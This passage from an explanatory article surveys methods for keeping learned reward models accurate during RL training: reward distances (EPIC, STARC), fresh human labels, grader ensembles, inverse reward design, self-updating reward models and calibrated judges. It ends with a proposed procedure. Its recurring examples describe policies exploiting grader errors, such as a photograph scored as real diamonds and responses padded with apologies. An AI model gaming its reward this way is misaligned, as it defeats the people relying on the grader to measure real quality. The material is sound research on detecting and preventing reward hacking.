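*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC samples so widely that it evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. EPIC's random pairs of situations can include impossible steps, such as an empty room turning directly into a room full of diamonds.

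*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, also takes account of how the environment works. If the press succeeds four times in five, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 8, so it leads to the same choices as a flat reward of 8 for running the press. STARC removes this kind of difference as well as shaping, rescales both rewards to a standard size and then measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order.

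They also proved a guarantee in both directions. If the learned reward prefers policy B to policy A, then switching from A to B loses at most

U × (best − worst) × d

where d is the STARC distance, "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under the true reward, and U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some switch that the learned reward approves and that loses at least a smaller constant times the same quantities. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for avoiding large losses. EPIC lacks this property, and it can even give a distance above zero to two rewards that rank every policy identically. In small, randomly generated environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

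However, STARC's answer holds for only one environment. If the press wears out and succeeds only half the time, the first reward averages 5 and the flat one still gives 8, so they are no longer equivalent. Developers don't need a full description of the environment, because they can estimate the distance from samples, but the estimates can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90 instead of 0. Rewards that were not equivalent had even larger estimated distances, so the ranking was still correct.

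A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a bad result, either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances from a reference reward on two sets of simulated robot tasks. The distances had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08). This is consistent with the proofs, which guarantee good results when the distance is small. At larger distances, some rewards still train good policies, as the faulty goal reward did.

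Developers can use either distance to evaluate a learned reward only if they have the intended reward to compare it with. That is possible in benchmarks but, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, rarely elsewhere. The distances also add little when a grader gives a single score to a finished plan. There are no intermediate steps to shape, so the comparison is just the correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones, and a company that had the true scores would hardly need the grader.

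Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other instead. They argue that if several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right, and carefully examining one provides some assurance about the others. This works best when the graders have different sources of error. Two copies of the two-feature grader, trained on the same labels, would have a distance of zero, and both would give a photograph 0.9s.

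## Which changes to the grader keep it accurate as plans change?

A frozen grader becomes less accurate as training moves the policy towards plans that the grader misjudges. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, for instance with a divergence penalty. They can also change the grader during the run. The most important factor in such a change is the source of the new information, which may be people, other graders or the grader's own scores.

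### Fresh human labels

The most direct method is to have people judge the current policy's plans and retrain the grader on their answers. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, the original labels stop being enough because they cover responses from the starting model, which mostly deserve low scores. The reward model can therefore become miscalibrated at the high scores that training pushes the model toward. Retraining on the old labels with more weight on the relevant plans takes less work, but it can't make up for missing labels on new kinds of plan.

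*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of relabelling. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model chose between them in place of a human. The researchers then retrained a small reward model and optimised the policy against it. They compared training the small model on only the newest labels, a sample from every round, and all the labels so far. Using all the labels worked far better, although each round of reward-model training took longer than the last. A likely reason is that once a policy stops writing photograph plans, its newest plans contain no examples of them, so a reward model retrained on those alone would not learn to score photographs low. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after four.

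In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied how often to relabel. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons between responses, judged by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Another retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. The best version also updated after every 64, and chose which responses to compare by how uncertain their rewards were. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the version that used 200,000 from the starting policy.

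Fresh labels account for only part of that tenfold saving, because the best version also used uncertainty and a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing.

There is no general rule for how many labels are enough. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* supports collecting them close to the current policy's output but doesn't derive a number. In the diamond training run, photographs made up 1.2% of plans after two rounds and 9.3% after four, when the plans were at their best. If people judged 50 random plans every two rounds, they would have a 45% chance of seeing a photograph at the first check and a 99% chance at the second, just in time to act before the plans got worse.

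For research plans, the main obstacle is the expert time that comparisons take. Goel and colleagues gave their experts 45 minutes per judgement. At that rate, a round of 1,000 comparisons could take 750 hours, and 20,000 comparisons could take 15,000, with only one expert judging each pair.

People's answers also depend on what they believe the policy can do. An expert who doubts that an AI could operate a diamond press may prefer the plan to reopen a mine. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video of an agent's behaviour significantly changed people's preferences. The paper recommends showing raters examples from the current policy between rounds of labelling. The examples should be representative, since a flattering selection would bias the labels.

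### Several graders at once

A second approach is to train several graders and combine their scores. If each of n graders has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding graders shrinks only the second term. The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 plans, where true values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution.

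| Number of graders | Correlation between their errors | True value of the winning plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.24 |

If graders' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of graders is only as good as averaging two independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in training with a good ensemble of n unbiased graders, the true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. But graders fine-tuned from the same base model may share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

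Some shared errors are harmless, such as a bonus that every grader adds to all the plans for one request. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes these from shared errors that vary between responses, which a policy can still exploit after the graders' scores are averaged. A team that measures the correlation between its graders should therefore compare their errors on different plans for the same request.

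Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the reward models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the second, they also came from separate pretraining runs. Both did better than single reward models, and the second kind generalised better than the first, which fits the evidence that graders inherit preferences from their base models. But some reward hacking remained with both, because all the models in an ensemble made similar mistakes.

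*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported the same limit on school maths problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had again learned templates of bad reasoning that most evaluators rated as good.

A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score instead of the average. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early study of ensembles that used a large reward model in place of human raters, averaging brought limited improvements. The researchers who studied repeated relabelling therefore also tried the lowest score from their successive reward models.

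Suppose three graders give the press plan 8, 7.5 and 7, and a photograph plan 10, 10 and 4. The photograph plan wins on the average score, by 8 to 7.5, but the press plan wins on the lowest score, by 7 to 4. If the third grader had also given the photograph plan 10, it would have won under both rules. Using the lowest score also requires the graders to share a scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a grader whose scores all happened to be low would decide every comparison unless the team first subtracted each grader's average for the request.

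The cautious rule has a drawback too, because a brilliant plan that one grader misjudges could also score 10, 10 and 4. A person might be able to tell that plan from the photograph, but not from the scores alone.

### Asking people which criterion is right

Developers can keep several possible criteria open and ask people about the cases where they differ. An early version of this idea treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. For a candidate set of true weights w, this gives

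P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average features that result from following the written reward in those situations, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) prevents a candidate from looking likely just because it scores everything highly. Two candidates that would lead to the same behaviour in those situations are equally likely unless one was more plausible beforehand.

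The researchers tested this with a simulated robot whose designer had considered dirt, grass and targets, but not lava. The written reward was therefore unreliable for lava, and a robot that maximised it as written might drive through lava. Another robot sampled many candidate rewards and chose a route that did well even when each step received the lowest score any candidate gave it. This robot reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of ground, but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava.

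The two-feature grader has the same ambiguity. Its training data fit a criterion that scores only real diamonds and another that scores only what the camera shows. Real diamonds on camera score s under both. A photograph scores s under the camera criterion and 0 under the other, and an unlit vault of real diamonds gets the opposite scores. A cautious agent would make diamonds in view of the camera and avoid both the photograph and the vault, even though the vault's diamonds are real. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. In the diamond example, one question about the photograph would establish which criterion the designer intended.

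In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried asking which reward was intended in the game where agents had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving rewards, and their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one that favoured reaching the end of the level and one that favoured getting the coin. A person could pick the right one by comparing an image that scored highly under each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

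| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent using the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent using the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person therefore gave a result about six points better than averaging. Even so, the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the ordinary agent had no extra practice on the new levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates. Finding them is the hard part for a grader of written plans. If the intended criterion isn't among the candidates, no answer will select it, and if the candidates differ only in how they score a perfect fake diamond, people can't give the right answer.

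Asghari and colleagues apply a related idea to language models. Their reward model has several output heads, and the algorithm uses the uncertainty estimated from them to choose which responses to compare. But the heads share most of one network, so an error in the shared part may cause them all to make the same mistake.

### Updating the grader from the policy's own behaviour

Two papers from 2026 describe ways to update a reward model during training without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem it addresses, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept exploiting this, and training collapsed.

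R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal numbers for each response as well as the text. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group, treats the highest-scoring one as the better one, and adjusts the part of the reward model that combines the text with the internal numbers. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen. Another term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group, which otherwise tend to become nearly identical late in training.

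The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 test pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. But the test pairs came from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled collection, not from the policy's own responses late in training, where drift would appear.

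The update itself would not correct the preference for apologies. If the grader overrates them, the highest-scoring response probably contains one, and the update labels it the winner. The Bradley-Terry loss then widens the gap between its score and the loser's. Similarly, if the two-feature grader compares a photograph with an empty room, the photograph wins and the weight on the camera increases.

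The policy's internal numbers may still help to separate normal responses from ones that exploit the reward model. When Huang and colleagues sorted responses into these two groups by hand, the average similarity of the internal numbers was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploitative ones and only 0.45 between the groups. However, a person had to label which group was bad.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, a method that avoids one weakness of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In one example, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing them would train the reward model to prefer the second for no good reason. SAVE instead predicts the policy's average score for each request, here 5.375, and trains the reward model to raise the scores of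 responses above that average and lower the scores of those below it. Both correct answers are above it, so SAVE doesn't train the reward model to lower either score. SAVE also ignores responses too close to the average, particularly early in training.

The table shows the reward model's average score on six benchmarks after different kinds of update.

| Update to the reward model | Responses from Qwen2.5-3B | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
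|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest score paired with lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE with the group's average in place of a learned prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |

The gains are small, and more training on old data achieves part of them. On the benchmark of human preferences, SAVE lowered the score from 68.4 to 67.5 with one policy and raised it to 68.6 with the other. A seemingly minor change, replacing the learned prediction with the group's average, left the score about eight points below SAVE's, so running such updates without an outside check is risky.

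Wang and colleagues also tested R2M, with a different reward model. R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate by 1.1 points with one policy and 0.3 with the other, compared with 2.9 to 6.1 points in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy in training naturally produces responses that expose the reward model's errors. Their proof assumes that the self-supervised loss rises as those errors grow. This assumption can fail for a grader that confidently overrates every photograph, because its loss can be low while its error is large. The policy may well produce the difficult cases, but their labels still come from the grader itself.

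In both methods, the only human judgements are those in the data that trained the original reward model. R2M stays close to that model by freezing most of it, and SAVE by using a very low learning rate. Such updates may make better use of old judgements, but they can't show that people would reject a new kind of plan. Wang and colleagues say that studies of human preferences would give stronger evidence.

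### Calibrated judges

Another option is to correct a judge's confidence with a small set of labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a judge with 26 billion parameters gives a probability p that an answer is correct. The researchers average p over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it:

reward = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and froze both numbers before training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71.

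In the main run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The gap was 0.09 to 0.13 for a judge that used the same base model but took its scores from the model's ordinary word probabilities. The policy's score on a maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key. When trained with random rewards, it reached only 72.8%.

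The judge's calibration did not hold on harder problems. When the researchers trained on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. One cause is the lower share of correct answers, which was 36% in the data used for calibration. If only that share changes, from 36% to 17%, an answer that deserved a probability of 0.5 now deserves 0.27. The reverse effect would explain why the judge was slightly too cautious in the main run, where the policy got far more than 36% right.

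A small number of new labels can reduce this kind of error. For answers to programming tasks, refitting the two numbers on 100 labels cut the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The researchers propose the same remedy for hard maths problems but haven't tested it on them. Refitting leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't fix a grader that ranks a photograph above a working press.

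These results come from one run per reward, on maths tasks, with a judge far larger than the policy. The tasks had answer keys, which open-ended plans lack, so a judge of plans would have to predict expert approval instead of correctness. Before discussion, the researchers in TASTE agreed on only 53% of comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard, that would mean about 62% of experts preferred the more popular proposal in each pair. A perfectly calibrated judge's confidence would then never exceed about 62%, which would give the policy a weak signal.

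### A procedure for a training run

A team could combine these methods using the procedure below. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have stronger evidence than others. The procedure leaves out self-supervised updates because neither paper on them checked its results with people.

1. Build at least two graders on different base models, and keep one out of the reward as a check. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments support the variety, and a separate grader exposed the divergence in Goel and colleagues' run.

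2. Every 25 steps or so, have people judge about 100 of the current policy's plans without seeing the scores. Include some of the highest-scoring plans, some on which the graders disagree and a random sample. Experiments with simulated raters support fresh labels and the use of uncertainty. The interval and the mix are judgement calls.

3. Before people start, show them a representative sample of the policy's recent work. One human study supports this.

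4. If the grader orders the plans correctly but its probabilities are too high or too low, refit the calibration. This has worked on fixed sets of answers, but not yet during a run. If the order is wrong, add the new labels to all the old ones and retrain the grader from its base model. Four rounds with simulated raters support pooling the labels.

5. Look for a feature that the overrated plans share, such as a photograph, and ask people about plans that have the feature without the quality it usually accompanies. The direct evidence for asking such a question comes from CoinRun.

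6. After correcting the grader, restart the policy from the original model if the budget allows. In the simulated rounds, this was more reliable than continuing with a policy that had already exploited the old grader.

7. Pause the run if the experts agree with one another no more often than chance, even after discussion. More labels of that kind would give the grader little to learn from. No experiment has tested this rule, but without it a team could keep retraining its grader on noise.
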